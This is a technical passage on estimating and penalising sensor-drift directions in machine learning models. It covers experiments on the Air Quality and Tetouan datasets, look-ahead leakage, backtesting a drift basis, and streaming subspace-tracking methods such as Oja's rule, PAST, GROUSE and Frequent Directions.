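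Suppose that readings within each class are normal with variance 1 in every direction, and that $m$ has length 1.5. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the classes misclassifies 6.7% of each class, so its overall error is 6.7% whatever the mixture, and the drift does not reduce its accuracy. If the engineer knew the new shares, the best response would be to add $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the score and keep the direction unchanged. A very strong drift-aligned penalty would instead make the score constant along $m$, and the classifier could do no better than guess. A weaker penalty would pull the predicted probabilities towards the middle.

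Covariance methods find the same direction. In this example the variance along $m$ is $1 + 4p(1-p) \times 2.25$, where $p$ is the share of the class at $m$, and the variance falls from 3.25 to 2.89. Ageing can also lower the variance by making the sensor less sensitive, so the fall rules out ageing only if the engineer knows that ageing just adds a constant to the readings, which would leave the variance unchanged.

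With more classes, the mean can move along any combination of the differences between class means. Six gases allow up to five independent directions, so a rank-four basis could lie entirely within the space that separates the gases. This matters in the gas-sensor archive because the mixture changes between batches. Landers handles it there by building the basis from labelled exposures and known concentrations.

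### Three bases for the Air Quality record

The Air Quality experiment shows what can happen when a basis mixes ageing with other kinds of movement. The model predicts the carbon monoxide concentration measured by a reference instrument. Its eight inputs are the five gas sensors, temperature, and relative and absolute humidity. Landers had 1,573 complete hourly readings from the 12 training weeks, 580 from the next four weeks for validation, and 5,191 for deployment. The risk is the mean squared error in each two-week block.

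Landers compared three ways of building the basis, all of them retrospective:

- The all-covariate basis uses the movements of all eight inputs.
- The target-orthogonal basis uses only the five gas sensors. Landers first removed a linear target direction, learned from the training labels, and then took the top two singular vectors of the remaining block-mean differences. The entries for the weather inputs are zero.
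- The weather-residualised basis uses the part of the sensors' movement that the weather does not explain.

For each basis, Landers trained models from ten random seeds and compared each with an unpenalised model from the same seed.

| Basis | Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Seeds with lower error | Seeds with lower volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All covariates | Large, chosen by validation | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
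| Target-orthogonal sensors | 0.003, chosen by validation | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weather-residualised sensors | 0.03, not chosen by validation | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The improvement from the target-orthogonal basis is consistent but small. Mean error fell from 0.449 to 0.432, or about 4%, and mean volatility fell from 0.073 to 0.069. An isotropic penalty gave a lower mean error, 0.415, but a higher volatility, 0.077. The nine wins out of ten seeds show that the result depends little on training randomness, but they are not independent evidence about sensor drift, because all ten seeds share one record and one split.

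The weather-residualised basis gave lower mean error and lower mean volatility than the target-orthogonal one. But it reduced volatility in only six seeds, so a few seeds may account for much of the average improvement. Landers reports the result only as a sensitivity check because validation would have selected a stronger penalty for this basis, and therefore a different model.

### Why the all-covariate basis made the error worse

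Landers describes the all-covariate basis as over-regularising, meaning that it is so broad that the penalty suppresses useful signal along with the drift. *Sparse Group Fused Lasso for Model Segmentation* (2019), which analyses the same record, finds that almost all of the gas sensors correlate strongly with every true pollutant concentration. The sensor nominally intended for hydrocarbons is the strongest predictor of every pollutant, tied with one other sensor for nitrogen oxides. So when the air becomes more polluted, several sensor means move together along a direction that the model needs.

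The weather inputs add another problem, because the model may use them to correct the gas sensors. Suppose a sensor reads $s = c + 0.5\tau$, where $c$ is the pollutant concentration and $\tau$ the temperature, both in standardised units. The best prediction of $c$ is then $s - 0.5\tau$. From summer to winter, the temperature falls by 2 and the concentration rises by 0.6, so $s$ changes by $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ and the input vector $(s, \tau)$ moves by $(-0.4, -2)$.

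The unpenalised model handles this movement correctly, since its prediction changes by $-0.4 + 1 = 0.6$. A very strong penalty along the direction of movement forces this change to zero, so the model misses the whole rise in pollution. To do this, training has to reduce the temperature correction from 0.5 to 0.2 per unit of sensor weight. The prediction is then proportional to $c + 0.3\tau$, so it also varies with temperature when pollution is constant.

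The strong penalty probably scored well in validation despite being harmful because the four validation weeks came directly after the 12 training weeks, so the seasons had changed little. Over such a short period, reducing the weight on the sensors or weakening the temperature correction may barely increase the error, and might even improve the fit by making the model simpler. The harm would appear only during the 40 weeks of deployment. If this is the reason, a validation period cannot protect against a bad basis unless it contains some of the movement that the model will meet later.

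### Which outside knowledge helps

The remedies all add information that the unlabelled readings lack. The simplest is to restrict the basis to channels known to age. In the Air Quality record, this means setting the weather entries of each block-mean difference to zero. To do this, the engineer has to know that the weather instruments are stable, or at least that changes in their readings mostly reflect real weather.

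This restriction does not remove real changes in pollution, and it can introduce a new error. In the temperature example, the inputs move along $(-0.4, -2)$, but the restriction keeps only the sensor's $-0.4$. A penalty on this basis would make the model less sensitive to the gas sensor, even though the weather and the pollution caused the movement and the sensor had not aged.

**Removing the target direction** requires labels only from the training period. The engineer finds a unit vector $u$ that represents the target and replaces each difference $d$ with $(I - uu^\top)d$. The resulting basis is orthogonal to $u$. The projection also discards any ageing along $u$, so the penalty does not protect against it.

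Two natural choices for $u$ are the vector of regression weights $w$, which gives the best linear prediction, and the response direction, which describes how the readings change when the target changes. They differ when one sensor helps to correct another. Suppose one sensor reads $c + h$, where $h$ is the effect of humidity, and a companion sensor reads only $h$. The response direction is $(1, 0)$, because the pollutant changes only the first reading. The regression weights are $(1, -1)$, because the best prediction subtracts the companion's reading.

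If the companion ages, the readings drift along $(0, 1)$ and the prediction becomes inaccurate. Removing the response direction leaves this drift intact, so a penalty can reduce the model's reliance on the companion, but this also makes the humidity correction worse. Removing the direction of the regression weights turns the drift into $(0.5, 0.5)$. The model's prediction already doesn't change along that direction, so the penalty has no effect.

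The same is true of any linear model with weights $w$, because a direction $v$ at right angles to $w$ has $w^\top v = 0$, so the penalty is zero from the start. Landers calls the vector a supervised linear target direction, which most naturally means the regression weights. If so, the benefit in the Air Quality experiment must come mainly from nonlinear parts of the model, or from differences between its weights and those of the separate linear fit. This may be one reason the improvement was small. The model's mean squared sensitivity along the block-to-block movement was 0.079 with and without the penalty, although the weak penalty could also explain that.

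**Regressing out known causes** requires measurements of those causes and a stable relation between them and the sensors. In the temperature example, the engineer fits the coefficient 0.5 on early data and subtracts 0.5 times the temperature change from the sensor's movement. If the sensor has also aged and now reads 0.3 too high, its mean moves by

$$0.6 - 1 + 0.3 = -0.1$$

between summer and winter. Subtracting the weather effect of $-1$ leaves 0.9, of which 0.6 is real pollution and 0.3 is ageing. The correction has removed the weather, but most of what remains is still signal.

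The fitted coefficient may also be wrong, because a relation fitted over one season may not hold in the next. If pollution rises in cold weather during the fitting period, the regression attributes some of the pollution to the temperature. If a steady ageing trend coincides with a seasonal one, the engineer may similarly subtract real ageing along with the effect of the weather.

Reference samples address the problem most directly. The engineer exposes the array to a known gas at a known concentration, waits some months, and repeats the measurement under the same conditions. Since the target is the same both times, any systematic change in the reading is nuisance drift. In the example above, the reference reading would rise by 0.3. In the opening example, comparing the reference readings would show whether sensor A or sensor B had aged.

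Reference samples require equipment and labour, and they show only how the array ages under the conditions tested. If a sensor loses 10% of its sensitivity, its response to a strong dose falls by a tenth, but its response to clean air may not change. Testing with a single reference gas would also not reveal that a sensor has become less responsive to another gas. The engineer therefore needs several gases and concentrations, but far fewer labelled readings than full retraining would take.

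### Similar methods in chemistry and speech

Chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, has a method of this kind called external parameter orthogonalisation. For example, an analyst may want to measure the sugar content of fruit from its light spectrum, which also depends on the fruit's temperature. The analyst measures the same fruit at several temperatures, computes the differences between the mean spectra, and finds their principal directions. Before fitting a model, the analyst projects all spectra onto the space at right angles to these directions, which removes most of the temperature effect.

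Speaker recognition has the same problem with telephones and microphones, which change the recording of a voice without changing the speaker. Nuisance attribute projection compares recordings of the same person made over different channels, finds the directions in which they differ most, and removes those directions from the features. This requires outside knowledge of who is speaking in each training recording.

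Inter-dataset variability compensation computes the mean of each of several datasets, finds the directions in which the means differ, and removes those directions. It does not need matched recordings of the same person. The method resembles estimating drift from block means and relies on a similar assumption. That assumption fails when, for instance, one dataset contains more women than another, because their means then differ partly along directions that help to distinguish speakers.

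These methods delete the nuisance directions, whereas a drift-aligned penalty only discourages the model from using them. The two coincide when the penalty is infinitely strong. If $J_f(x)V = 0$ everywhere, the output never changes along $V$, and so

$$f(x) = f\big((I - VV^\top)x\big).$$

When a direction contains both ageing and signal, a finite penalty lets the model keep some sensitivity to it if that reduces the training loss enough. However, the training loss reflects only the signal's value before deployment, not how much ageing will follow.

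### When labels and covariates move together

Reference samples are often unavailable, and in many applications nobody can measure the same case twice. Chen and colleagues therefore ask what one can recover from unlabelled data if the change is limited in a particular way. Their model, sparse joint shift, allows the labels and at most $s$ features to change together. If $I$ is the set of these features and $I^c$ the set of all the others, the assumption is

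$$p_{\text{new}}(x_{I^c}\mid x_I, y) = p_{\text{old}}(x_{I^c}\mid x_I, y).$$

In words, given the label and the shifted features, the remaining features have the same distribution as before. Ordinary label shift is the special case in which $I$ is empty, and covariate shift confined to a few features is another.

One of their experiments simulates a coronavirus variant that affects older people more. In the old data, 40% of both the younger and the older people test positive. In the new data, the figures are 50% and 80%. To see how unlabelled data can reveal this, imagine a symptom that occurs in 70% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, whatever the person's age. If 60% of the older people now have the symptom, their share of positives must be

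$$\frac{0.60 - 0.20}{0.70 - 0.20} = 0.80.$$

If 45% of the younger people have the symptom, the same calculation gives 50%. This works only because the symptom's frequency differs between positive and negative cases and has not changed within either group.

Chen and colleagues state this requirement as linear independence. For any fixed values of the features that may have shifted, the distributions of the remaining features under the different labels must not be linear combinations of one another. They prove that this condition makes the new joint distribution of features and labels unique. The shift must also be sparse, because the condition needs some features that have not shifted.

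The opening example has too few sensors for this. Even if at most one sensor has aged, we can't tell from the readings whether it is A or B. Adding a third sensor, C, that also responds to the gas would solve the problem. If only A's reading has risen, either A has aged, or the concentration has risen and both B and C have aged in a way that hides it. Assuming that at most one sensor has aged rules out the second explanation. The readings fit both explanations, so the answer depends entirely on that assumption.

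The method, called SEES, searches for weights on the old labelled cases that make their features resemble those of the new cases. The weights may depend only on the label and a few features. The model's weighted error on the old cases is then an estimate of its error on the new ones. In the coronavirus experiment, the true change in accuracy was 15.5 percentage points and SEES estimated 16.7. A method that assumes pure label shift estimated 26.3, and one that assumes pure covariate shift estimated 1.6.

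That simulation satisfies the assumption by construction. On three datasets with real differences between states or years, the version of SEES for continuous features had root-mean-square errors of 2.9, 1.9 and 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1 for the label-shift method and 5.2, 3.4 and 5.0 for the covariate-shift method. The version for discrete features was slightly worse than the label-shift method on the last dataset, with an error of 2.2. All the methods' errors tended to grow when more features shifted together with the labels.

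An engineer could use estimated class shares to clean up a drift estimate, although Chen and colleagues do not try this. If $\mu_y$ is the mean reading for class $y$ in training and $\Delta p_y$ is the estimated change in its share between two blocks, the corrected difference is

$$d - \sum_y \Delta p_y\,\mu_y.$$

In the class-mix example this gives $0.4m - (0.2m + 0.2m) = 0$, so the false drift direction disappears.

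For an ageing gas array, though, the assumption is doubtful. Ageing may affect most of the features, in which case the change isn't sparse. Even a single ageing sensor can violate the assumption. When the dose of a gas varies, the sensors' readings usually rise and fall together. If one sensor starts to read 2 too high, a reading of 5 now corresponds to what used to be a reading of 3, so the other sensors read lower than they used to when that sensor read 5. Their distribution given that reading and the gas has changed, although none of them has aged. Sparse joint shift is therefore better suited to changes in who or what is being measured than to changes in the instruments. An ageing array probably still needs periodic reference measurements.

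## Estimating before deployment or in retrospect

The three Air Quality bases in the previous comparison all came from readings that arrived during deployment. An engineer who froze the model after the first 16 weeks could not have had them. To find out whether a drift-aligned penalty would have helped that engineer, one has to repeat the experiment with a predeployment basis, which uses only the readings available when training ends. (Derivations and worked examples below that name no source, including everything on ageing, seasons and backtesting, are original reasoning with invented numbers, not published results.)

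### What each basis is good for

A retrospective basis can explain a past period. If a classifier lost accuracy last winter, the engineer can compute the main directions in which the covariates moved that winter, see which sensors they involve, and check whether the model's output changed sharply along them.

The retrospective basis is also a benchmark, because no other basis of the same rank captures more of the energy in the deployment differences. The gap between it and a predeployment basis shows how much the predeployment basis could have improved with better information. This gap is slightly too large, because the retrospective basis also fits the sampling noise in the deployment differences. The benchmark applies only to energy, and a basis that captures less energy can still give a lower prediction error.

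A model trained once can use only a basis estimated before deployment. The engineer updates a rolling estimate during deployment, so the training penalty can use it only if the engineer retrains the model.

Whether a basis is retrospective depends on the model. A basis computed from 2025 readings is retrospective for a model that was running that year, but a model trained in January 2026 can use it. If a laboratory stores a year of measurements and only then trains a model to classify them, it can also use the later readings. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes R software for finding data leakage, gives the general rule that an evaluation is meaningful only when the data split matches the prediction task.

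### Look-ahead without labels

Look-ahead is the use of information that was not available when the decision had to be made. Usually, some training data come from a later date than the test data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) adds that look-ahead can also come from preprocessing the data before setting the test part aside. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) warns against standardising training and test data together, because the test data's mean and variance then leak into training, even though no labels are involved. A retrospective drift basis leaks more useful information, because it shows the direction in which the test inputs will move.

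Suppose two sensors measure the same gas, each with an independent error of variance 0.25, and neither has drifted before deployment. The engineer has no reason to prefer one, so the model averages them. During deployment, sensor A shifts by 2. The average shifts by 1, and the mean squared error is $1 + 0.125 = 1.125$. A basis estimated in retrospect would point along sensor A, and a strong penalty on that direction would make the model rely on sensor B alone, reducing the error to 0.25. No one could have known to do this before deployment, because sensor B was just as likely to drift.

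Look-ahead helps most when the drift is unexpected. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) finds the same pattern in forecasting, where temporal leakage can inflate a classifier's measured performance much more during an unexpected shock, as in 2009. A basis estimated in retrospect will therefore tend to look best in the cases where one estimated before deployment would have failed.

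Minor steps in the calculation can also cause the leak. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), which predicts the fate of meltwater lakes on ice, identifies three: filling a gap by interpolating between the values on either side, smoothing with a window centred on the current day, and attaching whole-season statistics to every day. All three are acceptable in an inventory of past lakes but not in a forecast. In a sensor log, a two-week block that straddles the end of training causes the same problem, because its mean includes later readings. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity on a learning platform, recommends cutting every data source at the chosen date before aggregating anything.

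One can test how much look-ahead contributed by imposing strict time limits and seeing whether performance falls, as *Agentic Trading* (2026) suggests for trading systems. Landers did this for both regression datasets.

### Three bases on two records

In the Tetouan study, the model predicts electricity consumption in one of the city's three zones from 13 inputs: temperature, humidity, wind speed, two measures of diffuse flows and eight cyclic calendar features. Landers trained it on 17,280 rows from January to April 2017, validated it on 8,784 rows from May and June, and froze it for the monthly blocks from July to December.

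Landers estimated the retrospective bases from the deployment months and the predeployment bases from only the training and validation periods, which gave eight two-week blocks for Air Quality and six monthly blocks for Tetouan. The Air Quality bases used the gas sensors with the target direction removed, as before, and the Tetouan bases used all 13 inputs. A random plane served as a control on each dataset. All the bases had rank two, and the penalty strength was 0.003 for Air Quality and 0.01 for Tetouan. The table gives means over ten seeds, with wins counted against the unpenalised model from the same seed.

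| Dataset | Basis | Mean squared error | Volatility | Seeds with lower error | Seeds with lower volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | No penalty | 0.449 | 0.073 | – | – |
| Air Quality | Retrospective | 0.432 | 0.069 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Air Quality | Predeployment | 0.445 | 0.074 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Air Quality | Random | 0.460 | 0.079 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Tetouan | No penalty | 1.08 | 1.07 | – | – |
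| Tetouan | Retrospective | 0.682 | 0.307 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Tetouan | Predeployment | 0.686 | 0.360 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Tetouan | Random | 0.678 | 0.369 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

(Tetouan errors are in units of $10^8$ and volatilities in units of $10^{16}$.)

On Air Quality, most of the benefit disappears without look-ahead. The retrospective basis lowered the mean error by 0.017, and the predeployment basis lowered it by 0.004. Volatility did not improve. Seven wins in ten is also weak evidence, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. The predeployment basis beat the random plane in nine seeds on error and seven on volatility, so its direction may have mattered a little, but the comparison used only one random plane.

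The choice of penalty strength still involves a little look-ahead, because the predeployment basis includes the movement of the validation period and the validation loss selects the strength. The basis therefore fits the validation period better than it will fit deployment, which could favour too strong a penalty. It would be cleaner to select the strength with a basis from the training blocks alone and add the validation blocks afterwards, but Tetouan would then have only three differences for the selection.

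### A large angle and a high share of the energy

The largest principal angle between the predeployment and retrospective bases for Air Quality is 59.2°, yet the predeployment basis captures 90.7% of the deployment drift energy. As in the earlier rank-two example, this can happen when the drift lies mostly along one direction. Suppose the retrospective plane contains all the movement, with 87.4% of the energy along its first direction and 12.6% along its second. If the predeployment basis has the first direction exactly and is 59.2° off on the second, it captures

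$$0.874 + 0.126 \times \cos^2 59.2^\circ \approx 0.907.$$

The energy share is a better guide than the angle to whether an old basis is still useful for training, because it measures how much of the movement the penalty would have covered, whereas the angle only compares the planes.

Even so, 90.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Five sensor channels with one target direction removed leave a four-dimensional space, and both bases are planes in that space. A random plane there captures half of the energy on average. If nearly all the movement were along a single direction, about one random plane in 11 would capture 90.7% or more. The angle is even weaker evidence, because 28% of random planes in four dimensions come within 59.2° of a given plane. (The random plane in Landers's experiment was 65.9° away.)

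The energy share also doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to the movement. If the squared sensitivity is ten times higher along the missed movement than along the captured movement, the missed 9.3% affects the score slightly more than the other 90.7%. This could be one reason such a high share brought so little improvement.

### Why the Tetouan result is not evidence for the direction

On the Tetouan data, the predeployment basis lowered the error by more than a third, and the random plane lowered it just as much. The predeployment basis captured 92.5% of the energy, against 96.7% for the retrospective basis and only 17.7% for the random plane. If the improvement came from flattening the model along the drift, the random plane should have done much worse. The retrospective basis had the lowest mean volatility, but the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. Landers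 accepts that this dataset does not isolate the effect of direction.

Something else must explain most of the improvement, and general smoothing is a likely candidate. The model trained on data from January to April and then had to predict consumption in months whose calendar features it had never seen. A network can extrapolate wildly there, and almost any penalty that smooths the network will help. The results without a penalty fit this explanation. The standard deviation of the error across seeds was 1.11, larger than the mean of 1.08, so a few very bad models probably account for much of that mean.

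The isotropic penalty should then have helped too, but it lowered the error only to 1.01, perhaps because its strength, set to 0.0003 by validation, was too low. A random plane in 13 dimensions contains on average 2/13 of the model's squared sensitivity, so penalising one with strength 0.01 is roughly like an isotropic penalty of 0.0015, five times the strength used. Testing an isotropic penalty of 0.0015 and a few dozen random planes would show whether this explanation is right.

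The gas-sensor study has a better control, with ten random bases instead of one. Its rank-four predeployment basis gave a cross-entropy of 1.244 during deployment, compared with an average of 2.117 for the random bases and 2.151 without a penalty. It beat every random basis on all four measures Landers reports. Four random directions among 128 contain only about 3% of the squared sensitivity, so the random bases barely penalised the model. This is still good evidence that the chosen directions mattered, although the basis relied on labelled exposures.

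### When past movement predicts future movement

The direction of drift is easiest to estimate when sensors age steadily. If every sensor drifts at a constant rate, the direction never changes, so a longer history only makes the estimate more precise.

Sensors that age smoothly can still drift in a direction that changes over time. Suppose two sensors each drift by a total of 1, but the first approaches its final value with a time constant of three months and the second with one of two years. In the first three months, they move by 0.63 and 0.12. In the second year, when the first has almost stopped drifting, they move by 0.02 and 0.24. The direction has turned by about 75°, so a basis estimated from the first three months would capture only 7% of the drift energy in the second year. An engineer can often avoid this by letting new sensors settle before collecting the data for the basis.

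Seasonal movement is predictable once the log covers a full cycle, and sometimes half a cycle is enough. Suppose each input follows a pure annual sine wave, with its own amplitude and timing. Six months later, every input is equally far on the other side of its yearly average, so the movement from July to August is the reverse of the movement from January to February. Reversing the movements doesn't change the basis that a singular value decomposition produces, so the first and second halves of the year give the same basis. This probably explains much of the 92.5% on Tetouan, where the split falls at the middle of the year. Cyclic calendar features are normally encoded as sine and cosine waves, and temperature often roughly follows a sine wave.

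A season missing from the log is harder to predict when it brings new causes of drift. The predeployment period for Air Quality covers less than a third of a year. If people start to heat their homes in winter, the mixture of pollutants changes in a way that no one could predict from spring or summer readings.

A replaced sensor is worse, because the mean jumps along that sensor's own channels and the jump does not appear in the earlier log. If the old basis is a single direction with equal weights on 16 sensors, each with one feature, it captures one sixteenth of a jump in one sensor. The operator usually chooses the replacement date, so it makes sense to expose the old and new sensors to the same gas beforehand and measure the jump directly.

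### A backtest on the engineer's own log

A backtest can show how well the chosen method would have predicted past movements. It needs only the logged inputs:

1. Choose a past date with at least four or five blocks before it, and remove all later readings from a working copy of the log.
2. Run the whole procedure on what remains, including gap filling, any weather correction, the choice of rank and the estimate of $V_b$, where $b$ is the last block before the date. Keep the scale of the features fixed from the first date onwards.
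3. Add the next block and compute the movement of the mean, $d_{b+1}$.
4. Move the date forward by one block and repeat until the end of the log.
5. Compute the captured energy over all the dates:

$$C = \frac{\sum_b \|V_b^\top d_{b+1}\|^2}{\sum_b \|d_{b+1}\|^2}.$$

6. Compute the same fraction for about 1,000 random subspaces and for the top principal components of the within-block covariance.

Step 3 can appear to succeed even when there is no drift. The last movement in the estimate and the movement used for scoring share the mean of block $b$, which gives them the correlation of $-1/2$ described earlier. As a result, a direction taken from the latest difference will capture about 25% of the next one even with 128 features, far more than a random direction would. A rank-four basis from five blocks will capture about 40%. To prevent this, the engineer can divide the days of each block as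 in the split-half test, estimate the basis from one half, and use the other half of block $b$ as the starting point of $d_{b+1}$.

A low score can also be misleading. In the earlier example with 128 independent features and 80 readings per block, even the exact drift direction would capture only 8% of the observed movement, because the rest is sampling noise. The score therefore has to be compared with the controls rather than with 100%.

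The code is also worth testing for look-ahead. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) applies non-interference, the computer security requirement that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. In a backtest, the readings after the chosen date correspond to the secret inputs. The engineer can replace them all with random numbers and rerun the procedure. If $V_b$ changes at all, the estimate is using later information.

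The replaced sensor is an example of a failure. Suppose the mean moves by 0.3 per block, spread equally over the 16 sensors, and there is no noise. After eight such steps, a replacement shifts one sensor by 2. A rank-one basis captures 100% of each movement before the replacement and 15% of the movement that includes it. The next score is only 20%, because the jump now dominates the estimate, and the score takes 27 more blocks of ordinary ageing to return to 50%. If the engineer excludes the step with the replacement from the estimate, the score returns to 100% immediately.

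The next block is a suitable test for a basis that the engineer will update soon. If the model will stay frozen for a year, the engineer should also score each $V_b$ on the movements two to twelve months later, because the drift direction may turn too slowly for the change to show after one month.

Short logs give very few scores. If the backtest started after four blocks, the predeployment period would provide four scores for Air Quality and two for Tetouan. An engineer with so little history could run the backtest on the log of an older array of the same type, if one exists, to see how long that array's drift directions lasted.

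## Updating the estimate during deployment

A backtest measures how well a basis predicts the next movement from past readings alone. A rolling estimate repeats that calculation while the model runs. At the end of each block, the engineer adds the newest movement, gives the old ones less weight and recomputes the basis. Landers recommends a rolling basis for monitoring rather than for the training penalty. The hazard score has the shortest possible memory because its direction comes from the latest difference alone. A longer memory makes the direction steadier but partly out of date. Landers averages the scores over two or three blocks, but not the directions.

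(The rolling procedure, derivations and worked examples below are original unless they name a source, and the numbers in them are invented.)

### One update, step by step

The engineer keeps a $p \times p$ matrix $M$, where $p$ is the number of features, and starts it from the predeployment differences. At the end of block $b$:

1. Compute the block mean $\hat\mu_b$ on the training scale and the difference $d_b = \hat\mu_b - \hat\mu_{b-1}$.
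2. Compute the expected noise, $N_b = (1/n_b + 1/n_{b-1})\,\hat\Sigma$, from the numbers of readings in the two blocks and the within-block covariance. If neighbouring readings are correlated, use the long-run covariance.
3. Update the matrix with a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$M_b = \lambda M_{b-1} + (1-\lambda)\big(d_b d_b^\top - N_b\big).$$

4. Take the top $k$ eigenvectors of $M_b$ as the candidate basis.
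5. Run the acceptance checks.
6. If the candidate passes, publish it with today's date. Otherwise keep the old basis and record which check failed.

Most of the acceptance checks repeat, on the current data, the earlier tests of rank and of whether the drift is real. Both blocks need enough readings. The $k$-th eigenvalue has to exceed its threshold from shuffled data and be clearly larger than the next eigenvalue. Estimates from alternate days also have to agree to within a chosen angle.

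Because these tests run many times a year, false passes accumulate. With two-week blocks and a 5% threshold, a stream without drift would pass the shuffling test 1.3 times a year on average. These false passes tend to occur consecutively because neighbouring estimates share most of their data. A 1% threshold reduces the average to about one false pass every four years.

The candidate should also capture more energy than the published basis on movement that was not used to estimate the candidate. The engineer can hold out this movement by splitting the days as in the backtest. Requiring the candidate to do better in two consecutive blocks avoids many pointless changes but delays each update by a block.

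Checks of this kind cannot distinguish ageing from a real change in the target. If the engineer restricted the original basis to certain channels or removed the target direction, every later difference needs the same restriction or removal before it is added to $M$. Otherwise, automatic updates can gradually reintroduce the excluded directions.

Keeping the old basis when a check fails can be unsafe, because the basis may be stale. After several failures in a row, the monitor should report that it has no valid direction.

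### Fixed window or exponential forgetting

The engineer could instead average the last $W$ outer products with equal weight and discard everything older. In their review *Streaming PCA and Subspace Tracking*, Balzano, Chi and Lu (2018) write the exponential version as a recursion that multiplies the old matrix by a factor just below 1 before adding the new term. If the factor is exactly 1, old terms keep their full weight indefinitely.

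To compare the two fairly, one can match them. In a fixed window the average age of a difference is $(W-1)/2$ blocks, and with exponential weights it is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. These are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{W-1}{W+1},$$

which gives $\lambda = 7/9 \approx 0.78$ for a window of eight. The sum of the squared weights is then also the same, $1/W$, so both versions reduce independent noise by the same amount.

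After eight new blocks, the fixed window contains no older differences, whereas the exponential matrix still gives them 13% of the weight. In the earlier array of 16 sensors, ageing moves the mean by 0.3 per block. If a replacement shifted one sensor by 2, the jump would dominate both estimates at first, because its squared length is 4, against 0.09 for a step of ageing. The jump would leave the fixed window after eight blocks, and the basis would return to the ageing direction at once. With exponential weights, ageing would take about ten blocks to overtake the jump.

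A monitor with a fixed window can report a change of direction on a day when nothing happened, only because an old event has dropped out of the window. Exponential weights make that transition smoother. They also need no stored history, although eight vectors of 128 numbers take little memory. For most sensor logs, a fixed window is probably easier to explain and debug.

### When a full eigendecomposition is cheap enough

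A full eigendecomposition of a $p \times p$ symmetric matrix takes very roughly $10p^3$ arithmetic operations. For 128 features that is about 20 million, which an ordinary computer finishes in milliseconds. For 2,000 features it is 80 billion, which takes perhaps a few seconds. The calculation runs once per block, so even several minutes would be acceptable for a fortnightly update.

Memory is the first problem, because with 50,000 features $M$ has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes. Keeping a fixed window of the last $W$ whitened differences avoids storing $M$. If these differences are the rows of $D$, the $W \times W$ matrix $DD^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $D^\top D$. An eigenvector $q$ of $DD^\top$ with non-zero eigenvalue $\mu$ corresponds to the direction $D^\top q/\sqrt{\mu}$ in feature space. With eight differences, the engineer only has to decompose an $8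 \times 8$ matrix, however many features there are.

Streaming methods are more useful when the estimate must change with every reading, or when the history is too large to store. Balzano and colleagues note that storing a covariance matrix takes memory proportional to $p^2$, and building it from $n$ vectors takes time proportional to $np^2$. The methods they review instead update a $p \times k$ matrix $U$ directly.

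These methods estimate the top eigenvectors of the average of $xx^\top$, where $x$ is the incoming vector, and they do not subtract $N_b$. The differences therefore need whitening first, so that the noise is equal in every direction. In the formulas below, $x$ is a whitened difference, $w = U^\top x$ contains its coordinates in the current basis, and $r = x - Uw$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of that basis.

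Oja's rule, from 1982, moves the basis a little towards the new vector and makes the columns orthonormal again:

$$U \leftarrow \mathrm{orth}\big(U + \eta\, x w^\top\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how quickly the basis moves.

Projection approximation subspace tracking, or PAST, looks for the matrix $U$ that best reconstructs the past vectors from their coordinates, with older vectors discounted by $\lambda$. It keeps a small $k \times k$ matrix $R$ and updates

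$$R \leftarrow \big(\lambda R^{-1} + ww^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad U \leftarrow U + r\,(Rw)^\top.$$

$R$ shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a new vector moves a well-supported direction less than a poorly supported one. PAST does not keep the columns orthonormal, so the engineer has to orthonormalize them before publishing the basis.

GROUSE (Grassmannian rank-one update subspace estimation) rotates one direction of the basis towards the remainder:

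$$U \leftarrow U + \Big[(\cos\theta - 1)\frac{Uw}{\|Uw\|} + \sin\theta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}\Big]\frac{w^\top}{\|w\|}, \qquad \theta = \eta\,\|r\|\,\|Uw\|.$$

These updates turn the basis by similar amounts in a two-feature example where the current direction is $(1, 0)$ and the new difference is $(1, 1)$, 45° away. With $\eta = 0.1$, Oja's rule turns the basis by 5.2° and GROUSE by 5.7°. PAST turns it by 6.3° if $\lambda = 0.9$ and the discounted sum of earlier squared coordinates is 9. GROUSE's step size can also be set automatically, but with complete data that step would turn the basis by the full 45°, onto the new difference, including all its noise.

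Frequent Directions, which Edo Liberty introduced in 2013, keeps a summary matrix $B$ with $\ell$ rows, where $\ell$ is larger than $k$. New vectors fill the empty rows. When none are left, the algorithm computes the decomposition $B = PSQ^\top$, subtracts the smallest squared singular value $s_\ell^2$ from all of them, and thereby empties at least one row:

$$B \leftarrow \sqrt{S^2 - s_\ell^2 I}\;Q^\top.$$

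Along any unit direction, $B$ underestimates the sum of the vectors' squared projections by at most $1/\ell$ of their total squared length. Frequent Directions does not discount older vectors, but multiplying $B$ by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ before adding each new vector discounts them exponentially, and the same bound then applies to the discounted sums.

| Method | Memory | Operations per new vector | What controls forgetting |
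|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $p^2$ | $p^2$, plus about $10p^3$ for each new basis | $\lambda$ |
| Oja's rule | $pk$ | about $pk^2$ | Step size |
| PAST | $pk$ | about $pk$ | $\lambda$ |
| GROUSE | $pk$ | about $pk$ with complete data | Step size |
| Frequent Directions | $p\ell$ | about $p\ell$ on average, with spare rows | $\sqrt{\lambda}$ applied to $B$ |

GROUSE also handles missing channels by fitting $w$ only to the observed entries. Balzano and colleagues warn against filling the gaps with zeros, which biases the covariance.

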